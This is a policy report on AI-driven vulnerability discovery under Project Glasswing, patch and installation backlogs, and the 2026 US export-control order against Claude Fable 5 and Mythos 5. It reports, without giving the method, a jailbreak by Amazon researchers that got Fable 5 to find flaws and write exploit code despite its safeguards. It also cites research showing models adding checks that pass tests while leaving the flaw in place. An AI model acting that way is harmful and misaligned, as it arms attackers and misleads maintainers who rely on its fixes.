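3. Reporting: the finder privately tells the maintainers, the people responsible for the program.
4. Patching: the maintainers write a correction, test it and release it.
5. Installing: everyone who runs the program updates their copy.

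Frontier models have greatly sped up the first step, but they help less with patching, at least when they work alone. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to patch six serious and complex flaws. Few of the patches closed every known route of attack without changing how the program behaved. The models often corrected only part of the affected code, or added a check that passed the tests but left the cause in place. Newer models may do better, but a maintainer still has to check a patch before sending it to millions of users.

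By convention, people who find a flaw publish its details 90 days after discovering it, or about 45 days after a patch comes out. The 90-day deadline puts pressure on slow maintainers, and the wait after a patch gives users time to update. But if maintainers receive more reports than they can handle, some flaws will become public before a patch exists.

### What Glasswing has repaired

Anthropic (2026) publishes a dashboard of the flaws that its models have found in open-source software. On November 2 it showed these totals:

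| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Candidates found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

The reports include 3,225 that Anthropic sent straight to maintainers without outside review, often because the maintainers had asked for everything. Of the 6,009 confirmed flaws, only 1,862 had gone to maintainers. Some of the others were already known or not worth fixing, but Anthropic also held back real flaws because it and the firms lacked the capacity to report them. Anthropic calls human review "the rate limiting step".

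Maintainers have made modest progress on patching since the spring. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) shows that Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws and knew of 97 patches by May 22. By November, reports had roughly tripled and patches had risen more than sixfold, but maintainers had still patched only about 12% of the reported flaws. That share should rise, since many of the reports were recent.

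#### Why VulnCheck counts 217 fixes

Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reported a lower figure from the security company VulnCheck. Its researcher Patrick Garrity counted 217 flaws marked fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, which then held 7,349 findings. Another 4,866 had been reported to maintainers, 193 were waiting for Anthropic to report them, 1,654 were duplicates, and Anthropic had withdrawn 419.

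VulnCheck's 217 are part of Anthropic's 629, according to KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis that compared the two counts. Anthropic counts every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a patch, whether or not they replied to the report. VulnCheck counts only the ledger entries with the status "fixed". Anthropic's figure is the better estimate of patches released, though outsiders can check less of it.

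How quickly fixes appear to be accumulating also depends on which count is used. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) objected that Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings since September 8 but only 15 fixes. Over about the same period, however, the number of patches on Anthropic's dashboard rose by 208 to 629. Garrity (2026) had noted the earlier total of 421 in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*.

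Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a "duplicate" in the ledger as a flaw that Anthropic itself had recorded twice. VulnCheck also took the growing number of duplicates as a sign that other people were finding the flaws first, but that doesn't follow from this definition. The duplicates show that the total of 37,966 overstates the number of separate flaws. They also took up maintainers' time, because Anthropic had already reported many of them.

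Garrity's complaint about the burden on maintainers is stronger. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer program curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 he had published by November, he judged that 19 were not vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity, and had not yet assessed nine. The September ledger includes findings that both Claude and maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of these high or critical in severity, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. A maintainer who trusts Claude's ratings may therefore work on a minor flaw before a more serious one.

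Checking findings carefully before reporting them can reduce that burden. KIberblick runs its own small AI search for flaws and checks each finding before sending it. It says maintainers have fixed 80% of the 120 flaws it reported in 15 projects. Anthropic would need many more reviewers to check nearly 38,000 findings that thoroughly.

#### Repairs outside the public count

The dashboard leaves out flaws that Glasswing's partners find in their own products. In its May update, Anthropic said that about 50 partners had together found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Cloudflare, which helps run and protect websites, had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical severity. Mozilla had found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser.

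Partners can patch their own code faster because they don't have to wait for an outside volunteer. Business customers using Claude Opus 4.7, which was already on general sale, patched more than 2,100 flaws in their own code in three weeks. Serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took an average of two weeks to patch, and some open-source maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

The partners' private repairs may be Glasswing's largest benefit but are the hardest to verify. Anthropic reported how many flaws the partners had found but not how many they had fixed.

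### How long people take to install a patch

The largest backlog is in confirming flaws, but installing patches takes the longest for flaws that reach that stage. Organisations took a median of 87 days to patch flaws that attackers were known to exploit and 107 days to patch others, according to a Moody's report described in Poireault's *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds* (2026). The data are from February 2026, before Glasswing began.

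Verizon's annual report on data breaches gives a shorter median of 43 days to repair known exploited flaws, up from 32 the year before. But organisations patched only 26% of these flaws, according to CPO Magazine, so the median probably covers only completed repairs. IT Brew's *By the numbers* reported that the typical organisation had 16 such flaws to patch in 2025, up from 11 in 2024.

Attackers are much quicker than defenders. Of the exploitation that the security company Rapid7 tracked, 71% began within a week of a flaw's disclosure (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*). A patch can also help attackers, because they can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw without a frontier model.

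### When attackers get a similar model

The head start ends at the latest when an open-weight model matches the restricted model's hacking ability, because its developer cannot control who uses it. An attacker could gain the same capability sooner by jailbreaking a public model or stealing a partner's password.

Estimates of this lag vary with the skill that researchers measure:

- On hacking, the UK AI Security Institute put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten, according to the Moody's report.
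- Also on hacking, Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, measured six to seven months for GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai.
- On general ability, Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated about 4.4 months.
- Also on general ability, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found that on December 3 the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. Amazon Ergo, the best American one, was 177 days behind.

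The hacking estimates of four to seven months matter most here. Counted from April 7, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, that period ends between early August and early November 2026. The lead that Glasswing gave defenders on that model may therefore already be over, although attackers also need the money and computing power to run an equivalent one.

Holding a model back may not slow the competitors trying to match it. If it doesn't, each day that officials have the model before partners do shortens the partners' head start by a day. Officials can make up for this only by using the time to find flaws and report them to people who can fix them.

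### A worked example with 1,000 flaws

Suppose that selected defenders find 1,000 flaws on day 0. How many has a typical organisation repaired by day 30, 90 and 180? The example uses these assumptions:

- All 1,000 flaws are real and separate, and the defenders confirm and report them on day 0.
- The organisation runs all the affected software, and a flaw counts as repaired once the patch is installed.
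- Maintainers release every patch on day 14, except in the last case.
- In the last case, maintainers patch 124 of the 1,000 flaws over 180 days, at an even pace. This matches the 12.4% of Glasswing reports that had led to a patch by November.
- Installation follows a half-life: half of the outstanding installations happen in each median period. The example uses Moody's 107 days as the typical period and Verizon's 43 as the fast one.
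- Every patch works, and no new flaws appear.

If the median time to install a patch is *m* days, the share installed *t* days after release is then 1 − 2^(−t/m). By day 90, the patches have been out for 76 days. With a median of 107 days, the share installed is 1 − 2^(−76/107), or about 39%.

| Case | Repaired by day 30 | By day 90 | By day 180 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The maker runs the software itself and updates it at once | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
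| Fast installation | 227 | 706 | 931 |
| Typical installation | 98 | 389 | 659 |
| Glasswing's patching rate, typical installation | 2 | 15 | 51 |

A lead of a few weeks most helps companies that run their own software, such as an online service. Everyone else needs much longer than that to install patches. The partner stage for GPT-5.6 lasted 13 days, so in the first three cases it would have ended the day before the first patch came out.

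A lead of months helps more. With typical installation, an organisation has repaired 497 flaws by day 120 and 719 by day 210. Those two dates roughly match the range of the British estimate for open-weight models. Extending a 120-day lead by 30 days would add 89 repairs.

Faster installation would help more than a longer delay. Cutting the median installation time from 107 days to 43 raises the day-90 total from 389 to 706, which is more than the organisation would reach in twice the time at its old speed. In the last case neither change would achieve much, because maintainers have patched only 124 flaws by day 180.

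The example treats all flaws as equally dangerous, but some are much more likely to be exploited than others. *What exploited vulnerabilities have in common* (Tsarfaty and Begam, 2026) reports that real attacks concentrate on a small group of high-impact flaws. VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only two of 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic. At that rate, they would exploit four or five of the 1,000 flaws in the example. An organisation that repaired those first would get most of the benefit within weeks, but it is difficult to know which ones they are.

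### The Treasury's clearinghouse

Executive Order 14409 gave the Treasury until July 2 to form a clearinghouse for this work. Its tasks are to keep government and industry from scanning the same software twice, confirm flaws, and decide which fixes should go out first. The White House announced it as Gold Eagle on July 14 (K&L Gates, *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight*, 2026).

The tasks fit the problem well. Anthropic alone recorded more than 1,600 findings twice, and several companies searching the same programs will produce many more duplicates. A shared ranking could also help maintainers decide which reports to handle first when hundreds are marked urgent.

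However, Gold Eagle can't order anyone to fix a flaw. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) noted that officials had not explained how they would protect sensitive data or how the project would fit with CISA's existing programmes. They also had not named an agency to run it day to day, although The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* placed it in the Treasury. The Congressional Research Service found that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for it in the 2027 budget.

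Companies may also hesitate to take part. A cybersecurity lawyer warned in Pape's *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (2026) that a bank reporting its own flaws could expose itself to regulators or lawsuits. Experts interviewed for Geller's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) said the government's promises were overblown but thought the project could help organisations decide what to patch first.

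Gold Eagle was operating by July. The White House (2026) said the program had begun to receive and rank flaws, but didn't say how many flaws it had received or how many patches it had distributed. Later coverage doesn't give these figures either, so outsiders can't tell whether Gold Eagle has sped up repairs. A public table like Anthropic's, with a total for each step, would largely answer that question without revealing any individual flaws.

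### Public models and excluded defenders

Restricting the newest model protects little if models already on sale can find the same flaws. Anthropic conceded in May that many public models could find large numbers of flaws, and its customers have made 2,100 patches with Opus 4.7, which supports this. Garrity counted 18 flaws listed in the ledger that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them, so somebody else had independently found at least some of the flaws that Glasswing found.

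Mozilla's experience suggests that the newer model still made a large difference. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 with Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. The comparison is not exact, since the two versions contain different code and Mozilla may have searched harder the second time. But it suggests that a restricted model can give defenders a lead on flaws that public models miss, though not on easier ones, which attackers can already look for with public models.

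Delay also keeps the model from defenders who weren't selected for early access. A rural hospital needs patches, and staff to install them, more than it needs Mythos. A small software company loses much more from the delay, because its own programmers could fix the flaws Mythos found, and there may be no partner checking its products.

Some measures reduce this loss. The order told CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. In August, Anthropic offered $35 million in credits for work on open-source security, and since October 8 open-source maintainers have been able to ask the company to scan their projects. None of this fully replaces direct access for a company that sells closed software, so a short delay is easier to justify than a long one, especially if the developer admits software makers first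 and adds more every week.

### Evidence that the window helped

The number of flaws found doesn't show whether a head start helps defenders, because finding a flaw protects nobody until it is repaired. A low number of AI-assisted attacks is also ambiguous. *High-Severity Flaws Exploited in Three Days as Ransomware Dominates Q3* (Townsend, 2026) reports that Rapid7 saw AI in only 8% of the incidents it tracked in the third quarter of 2026. Restricted access may have held attackers back, or older methods may have worked well enough for them.

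Better evidence would start with the dates when defenders found each flaw, patched it and installed the patch, and the date of the first attack that used it. Anthropic's ledger provides some of this evidence. For each flaw it finds, the company posts a hash, a digital fingerprint of the details that anyone can check once the details are public. Because Anthropic updates the ledger in occasional batches, the hash proves only that the company had found the flaw by the date of the update.

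Researchers could then give the unpatched code to each new open-weight model and record when one first finds the flaw. If most users had installed the patch by then, the head start helped. But if a model that was already public on day 0 can find the flaw, early access gave defenders no exclusive lead on it.

About 50 organisations had Mythos Preview from April, and about 150 more joined Glasswing in June. Researchers could also compare successful attacks on these two groups, both during the eight weeks between and afterwards. They would have to allow for differences between members such as cloud providers and water companies, for example by comparing each member with its own earlier record. Anthropic has not named the June members, so it or the government would have to share the data.

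## The export-control order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Briefings, government tests and limited releases under Executive Order 14409 all depend on a developer's agreement. The Commerce Department acted without Anthropic's agreement on June 12, 2026, when it ordered the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both models off for all customers that night, and Fable 5 did not return until July 1.

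The department acted under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, not the executive order, and could have done so even if Trump had never signed the order. The two actions are easy to confuse because they came ten days apart. EFF, an online civil liberties group, wrote for example that the administration had imposed the controls in "a recent executive order".

### Three days from launch to shutdown

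On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, to Project Glasswing members. US officials had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had also approved the release, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

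Officials then learned that researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Reddie (2026) reports in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed on the finding.

Accounts differ on what happened next. An official said the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release, according to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*. Since both models were already in use, a pause would have meant withdrawing them. According to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said officials had asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or pull the model and that it had refused. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend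 access to Fable 5* (2026) does not mention such a request. The company called the episode "a misunderstanding" and said officials had given it only verbal evidence of a jailbreak.

Anthropic may have had very little time to respond. According to Dawn, the administration contacted the company on Friday, June 12, and the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Washington time that day. In a letter of June 18, two Democratic and two Republican House members asked how long the department had waited after first raising its concern, and whether Anthropic had had a chance to fix the problem (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

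Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick addressed the order to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. It required Anthropic to get an "individually-validated license" before giving either model to a foreign person anywhere in the world, according to *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report in News Times. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if Anthropic did not comply. By midnight both models were offline worldwide, according to the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. Anthropic's older models kept working.

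### The weakness that Amazon found

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the Amazon researchers' method led Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Fable 5's safeguards should have blocked these requests.

Anthropic objected that the finding was narrow. No tester had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, which would unlock a wide range of hacking skills. The company said Amazon's method had unlocked only routine defensive work, which the safeguards blocked as a precaution.

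To support this, Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tested could reproduce the exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its weaker models. Anthropic ran this comparison itself, but officials had the Amazon report and could have repeated the comparison. Kimi K2.7 comes from the Chinese company Moonshot, so if the results are right, keeping Fable 5 from Chinese users because of this finding would have denied them little.

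#### The government's reasons

In his letter, Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. He did not give the facts behind this judgement. An official gave Axios a more practical reason, saying the models had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, which might take a few weeks. This is the usual argument for giving defenders a head start, applied here to the government.

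Sacks described the jailbreak as much more serious than Anthropic did, saying it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Officials also reportedly feared that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos and might copy its abilities. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, cautioned that this report had a single source and that Anthropic said officials had never raised the matter.

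Hoefer described two standards that officials could apply. They could restrict a model only when it lets an adversary do something new, which would make Anthropic's comparison with other models a strong defence. Or they could restrict any model with a sufficiently dangerous ability, regardless of what else is available, which would make the comparison irrelevant. Hoefer took this stricter standard seriously because a government cannot take back a capability once it has spread. But the standard would also have applied to GPT-5.5, and the R Street Institute pointed out that the government had put no such controls on that model.

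Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, defended the decision before a House committee in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he said it "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When members asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said such assessments were CAISI's job. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested the versions of the safeguards from before and after the repair and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". Strong safeguards can still have a gap, but CAISI's reported finding makes it harder to see which test result justified a worldwide restriction.

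Some observers suspected that officials were punishing Anthropic, which had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export controls. The suspicion is reasonable, but officials who mainly wanted to hurt the company would have had little reason to lift the controls after 18 days.

### How a letter can bind one company

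The Export Control Reform Act lets the Commerce Department require licences for exports of commodities, software and technology. The department usually does this through public rules and a list of controlled items. But the act, as set out in the US Code's *Title 50* (2021), also lets the department tell a person "individually by specific notice" that an export needs a licence.

Lawyers call such a notice an "is informed" letter, and it takes effect without a published rule or public comment. Commerce has regularly sent these letters to American companies to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and has often followed them with public rules, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). Anthropic's letter was the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model, according to Greenberg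 Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

After receiving the letter, Anthropic could apply for a licence through the Bureau of Industry and Security's online portal, but it was unlikely to get one that way. Lutnick had cited a rule on military intelligence, and under the bureau's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*, officials review applications "with a presumption of denial".

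Ignoring the letter would have risked civil and criminal penalties. The act allows a civil fine of up to $300,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. A wilful violation is a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison.

#### An export that never leaves the country

Under the act, releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export, called a "deemed export", even though nothing crosses a border. Because people can take what they learn home with them, the Bureau of Industry and Security treats the release as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency.

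Suppose an American company shows controlled source code to a Canadian engineer who works in its San Francisco office on a temporary visa. The law treats this as an export to Canada, even though the code has not left the building. If the engineer later becomes a lawful permanent resident, she is no longer a "foreign person" and the company can show her the code without a licence.

Lutnick's letter applied this idea to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so Anthropic needed a licence to let its foreign employees use them, even at its headquarters.

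#### Two strained legal grounds

Lutnick relied on two provisions, and neither fits the letter well. The military intelligence rule lets the bureau require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that certain countries' military intelligence services will get an item. The rule names Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia and Venezuela, and covers others such as Iran and North Korea. The letter, however, covered every foreign person, including Canadians.

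Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepted that the models' reported hacking ability gave officials a factual basis for fearing their use by foreign military intelligence, but called a worldwide requirement on these grounds "without precedent". Officials could answer that a Russian agent can easily open an account in Canada. That would justify a broad restriction if Anthropic had no way to detect such accounts, but the letter did not explain why narrower measures would fail.

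The other provision, section 4817(b)(1) of the act, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used it before. It explicitly allows controls by letter, but it applies to technology that agencies have identified through a joint process. The US Code requires that process to include public notice and comment, and the four House members asked Lutnick whether the department had followed the process.

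Kessler told the House committee that no interagency review took place before the letter and none was required. He said such letters do not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review licence applications. That answer may suffice for the military intelligence rule, but it does not show that anyone had identified the models as an emerging technology in the way section 4817 requires.

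### Why Americans lost access too

The letter did not forbid Americans to use the models, but Anthropic cut them off because the requirement took effect immediately and the company could not reliably check nationality in real time.

The R Street Institute noted that people can open an account without stating their nationality. They can also hide their location with a virtual private network, which makes a connection appear to come from elsewhere. Even perfect location data would not have been enough, because the letter also covered foreign nationals inside the United States.

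Business customers made compliance even harder. Many companies build software that automatically sends requests to a model. Greenberg Traurig warned that if a foreign employee or contractor can use that software, the company may be giving them access to the model. Anthropic would therefore have had to know who was using its customers' systems as well as its own.

Even a good check introduced overnight would have left the company exposed to fines. If 100,000 foreign users tried to log in and the check stopped 99.9% of them, 100 would still get through. If each counted as one violation, the civil fines could reach $30 million or more.

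Reddie suggested that a complete shutdown may also have served a political purpose. It drew more attention than a partial one would have. But Anthropic faced severe penalties and had no time to build a nationality check, so it would probably have shut down completely even without a political motive.

The restriction also hindered efforts to make the models safer. Rozenshtein observed that barring foreign employees could exclude some of the researchers Anthropic needed to fix the weakness. The UK AI Security Institute lost access to the models while evaluating them, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). On June 14, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, asked the government to lift the restrictions.

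### How the models came back

Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost every day. On June 15 Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, joined a meeting at the Commerce Department. Lutnick held regular calls with the company, according to Dawn.

Meanwhile, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers, to stop the behaviour described in the Amazon report. Anthropic said the classifier blocked the method in more than 99% of cases. It would also make Fable 5 refuse more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

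On June 26 Lutnick partly relaxed the controls. He wrote in a letter that Anthropic's talks with the government had "yielded significant progress", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Organisations on a list attached to the letter could use Mythos 5 again, as could their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. The controls on Fable 5 remained in place.

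On June 30 Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models in a letter to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer. Cybersecurity News quoted the letter in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The table shows when foreign users needed a licence.

| Foreign users and model | From June 12 | From June 26 | From June 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff of listed organisations, Mythos 5 | Licence | No licence | No licence |
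| Anthropic's staff, Mythos 5 | Licence | No licence | No licence |
| Everyone else, Mythos 5 | Licence | Licence | No licence |
| Everyone, Fable 5 | Licence | Licence | No licence |

For four days, Anthropic's foreign staff could work with Mythos 5 but needed a licence for Fable 5, the version with stronger safeguards. This makes some sense if officials were worried about who could access the model, because Mythos 5 had a short list of known users, while anyone could open an account and try to jailbreak Fable 5.

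Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on July 1. Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government to restore access to Mythos 5 for the remaining Glasswing partners in the United States and abroad, although it no longer needed a licence to do so.

#### What Anthropic agreed to

Lutnick tied the end of the controls to promises from Anthropic. DW, citing a letter seen by Reuters, reported that the company had agreed to proactively detect and address security risks and to cooperate with the government. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* also described the controls as withdrawn in exchange for security commitments. In the June 26 letter, Lutnick had already noted a commitment to work with officials on "protocols and standards and releases".

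Anthropic gave more detail in its own announcement. It committed to:

- give officials early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, and assign staff to help with the tests
- investigate serious jailbreaks quickly, tell the government about them, and let it test the repairs
- provide research teams and computing power for joint work on AI security
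- work with the government and other developers on a shared voluntary standard for security and testing

Anthropic described these commitments as a mix of existing work and new proposals. They have no deadlines or penalties, and early access overlaps with the company's existing CAISI agreement. The company mainly added more staff, more computing power and faster warnings. These additions are modest compared with the loss of its two newest models, so the controls may have helped officials more in getting the weakness repaired than in winning lasting concessions.

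Anthropic also began work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners on a common scale for rating jailbreaks. The draft scale has four measures: how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can find it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's finding would score low on the first measure because weaker models could do the same work. A scale like this would help officials explain where they disagreed with a company.

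#### The power to do it again

The settlement did not limit the government's power. In the June 26 letter, Lutnick reserved the right to "reevaluate and adjust the scope of license requirements" if circumstances changed, and to change the list of approved organisations "at any time". On June 30 he withdrew "the controls in the June 12 letter", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, but he did not concede that the department had lacked the authority to impose them. Kessler told the House committee in July that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

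### Whether using a model counts as exporting it

When someone in Toronto asks Fable 5 a question, the model stays on a server and the user receives only its answer. Whether Anthropic has exported anything depends on what the law controls: the model's weights, its answers, or access to it.

The model weights most clearly fit the ordinary idea of controlled technology, but customers never receive them. Rozenshtein explained that a control on the weights would affect Anthropic's foreign employees but not ordinary users.

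The answers do reach the user, and some might qualify as technology, which the act defines to include information "necessary for the development, production, or use" of an item. An answer that helped someone build a controlled cyber weapon could meet this definition. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* pointed out that Lutnick's letter named the models, not particular answers. Mayer Brown added that the letter did not identify any controlled item that the models were necessary to make or use.

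Access was the broadest basis for control, and the letter could not have covered every foreign user without it. It is also the hardest basis to defend. Under federal export regulations (*15 C.F.R. § 734.15*, 2016), a release happens when an inspection or exchange gives a foreign person technology or source code, but a Fable 5 user sees neither the weights nor the source code.

The Commerce Department's past advice also weighs against the letter. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Bureau of Industry and Security concluded that using software remotely is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. According to Mayer Brown, companies have relied widely on these opinions, which were still on the bureau's website in June. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the bureau power over remote use. The bill suggests that its supporters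 thought the bureau lacked this power, although Congress sometimes legislates to confirm a power an agency already has.

#### The case for the government

The government's case starts from the purpose of export-control law. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, the export lawyer Dilyn Loveless (2026) argued that export controls have always covered intangible technology and software, and that a frontier model is exactly the kind of capability they exist to govern. On this view, if foreign intelligence officers can use a model to break into American networks, it matters little to the victims that the weights stayed in the United States.

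Officials could also argue that access to a model gradually gives away the technology through distillation, in which someone sends the model a huge number of questions and uses the answers to train another model. Anthropic itself has accused foreign developers, including the Chinese company DeepSeek, of copying its models' abilities in this way.

The Harvard Law Review essay compares distillation with reverse engineering. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and convert it into object code, which computers run. Experts can sometimes reconstruct the source code from the object code, but the rules on deemed exports still exclude object code. That makes it difficult to argue that the possibility of distillation alone turns access into a release. The comparison is imperfect, because distillation may be much easier than reconstructing source code. But the danger comes from bulk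 questioning, so it does not explain a ban on even one question from a Canadian programmer. Officials could limit bulk use instead.

Anthropic might also have used an exemption for software that a developer has already distributed widely. But its best argument is that users never receive the model, which makes it hard to claim that Anthropic has distributed it to them.

The letter's legal basis was therefore strongest when applied to foreign employees who could handle the weights and weakest when applied to ordinary customers, who made up almost everyone it affected.

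### Speech, due process and a lawsuit without a ruling

The Export Control Reform Act does not let officials restrict anything protected by section 203(b) of an older emergency-powers law, including "informational materials". This limit appears in section 4813(b) of the US Code and again, for emerging technologies, in section 4817, although the Harvard Law Review essay describes it as missing from the export rules. It is hard to say whether a model, or the text it produces, counts as informational material. The text more plausibly qualifies, because people read it for the information it contains.

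EFF argued more broadly that restrictions on AI models raise the same First Amendment concerns as the export controls on encryption software that it challenged in the 1990s. Those challenges helped establish that computer code can be protected speech. Hoefer concluded from the same period that the government can control code even when it has no physical form. They can both be right, because courts allow some restrictions on speech if the government justifies them sufficiently. The encryption cases also concerned people who wanted to publish their software, whereas Anthropic sells the use of a model and keeps the weights secret.

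The lawyer Marcus Burnside expected a due process challenge to the order. Due process generally requires the government to give people fair notice and a chance to respond before it takes away something they have a right to. Anthropic had no published standard to follow, and by its own account it received no written evidence before it had to comply. It also lost the use of its models without a hearing, which the act guarantees before a civil fine.

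Officials could defend the lack of notice by arguing that announcing the controls a week ahead would have given attackers a week to exploit the weakness. That may justify acting first and explaining later, but it does not explain why the public still depended on leaks three days after the shutdown to learn what the letter required.

Only one customer is known to have made these arguments in court. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, sued the government on June 23. Its developers, Canadians working from Canada, had relied on Anthropic's models. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026) reports that Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5. Legion also argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the act. It called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential" and asked the court to set the letter aside.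 Anthropic did not join the suit.

Legion got what it wanted when the controls ended. It dropped the case before a judge had decided whether the letter was lawful, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*.

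## Whether a developer can refuse

Executive Order 14409 sets no penalty for a developer that declines to brief officials, let them test a model or limit its release. But the government buys AI systems, controls exports and can bar a supplier from military work, so a developer has to consider how officials might respond to a refusal. Eight weeks after Trump signed the order, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) still listed whether the process was "truly voluntary after all" among the open questions.

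No developer is publicly known to have rejected a review under the order outright. The nearest case is from February 2026, when Anthropic refused to accept the Pentagon's contract terms. That dispute predated the order and was about how the military could use Claude, not when the public could have it. It still shows how far officials will go against an AI company that refuses them, and where courts have stopped them.

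### What a refusal could cost

| Possible cost | Legal basis | Use so far |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of foreign users | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | The Commerce Department restricted Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 |
| Loss of federal business | Agencies' power to choose suppliers and end contracts | In February 2026 Trump told every agency to stop using Anthropic's products; a federal court later ruled this unlawful retaliation |
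| Exclusion as a supply-chain risk | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 and 41 U.S.C. § 4713 | The Pentagon used both against Anthropic in March 2026 |
| An order to supply the model | Defense Production Act | Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened Anthropic with it in February 2026 but did not use it |
| Public pressure | None needed | Trump and Hegseth attacked Anthropic on social media; the White House called on Meta to submit its models |

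None of these laws makes it an offence to decline a review. Officials would need some other ground for acting against a developer that declined, such as a danger from the model or its maker. They could easily find one for a covered model, because the hacking ability that qualifies it for review is also a reason to restrict its export.

### Anthropic and the supply-chain label

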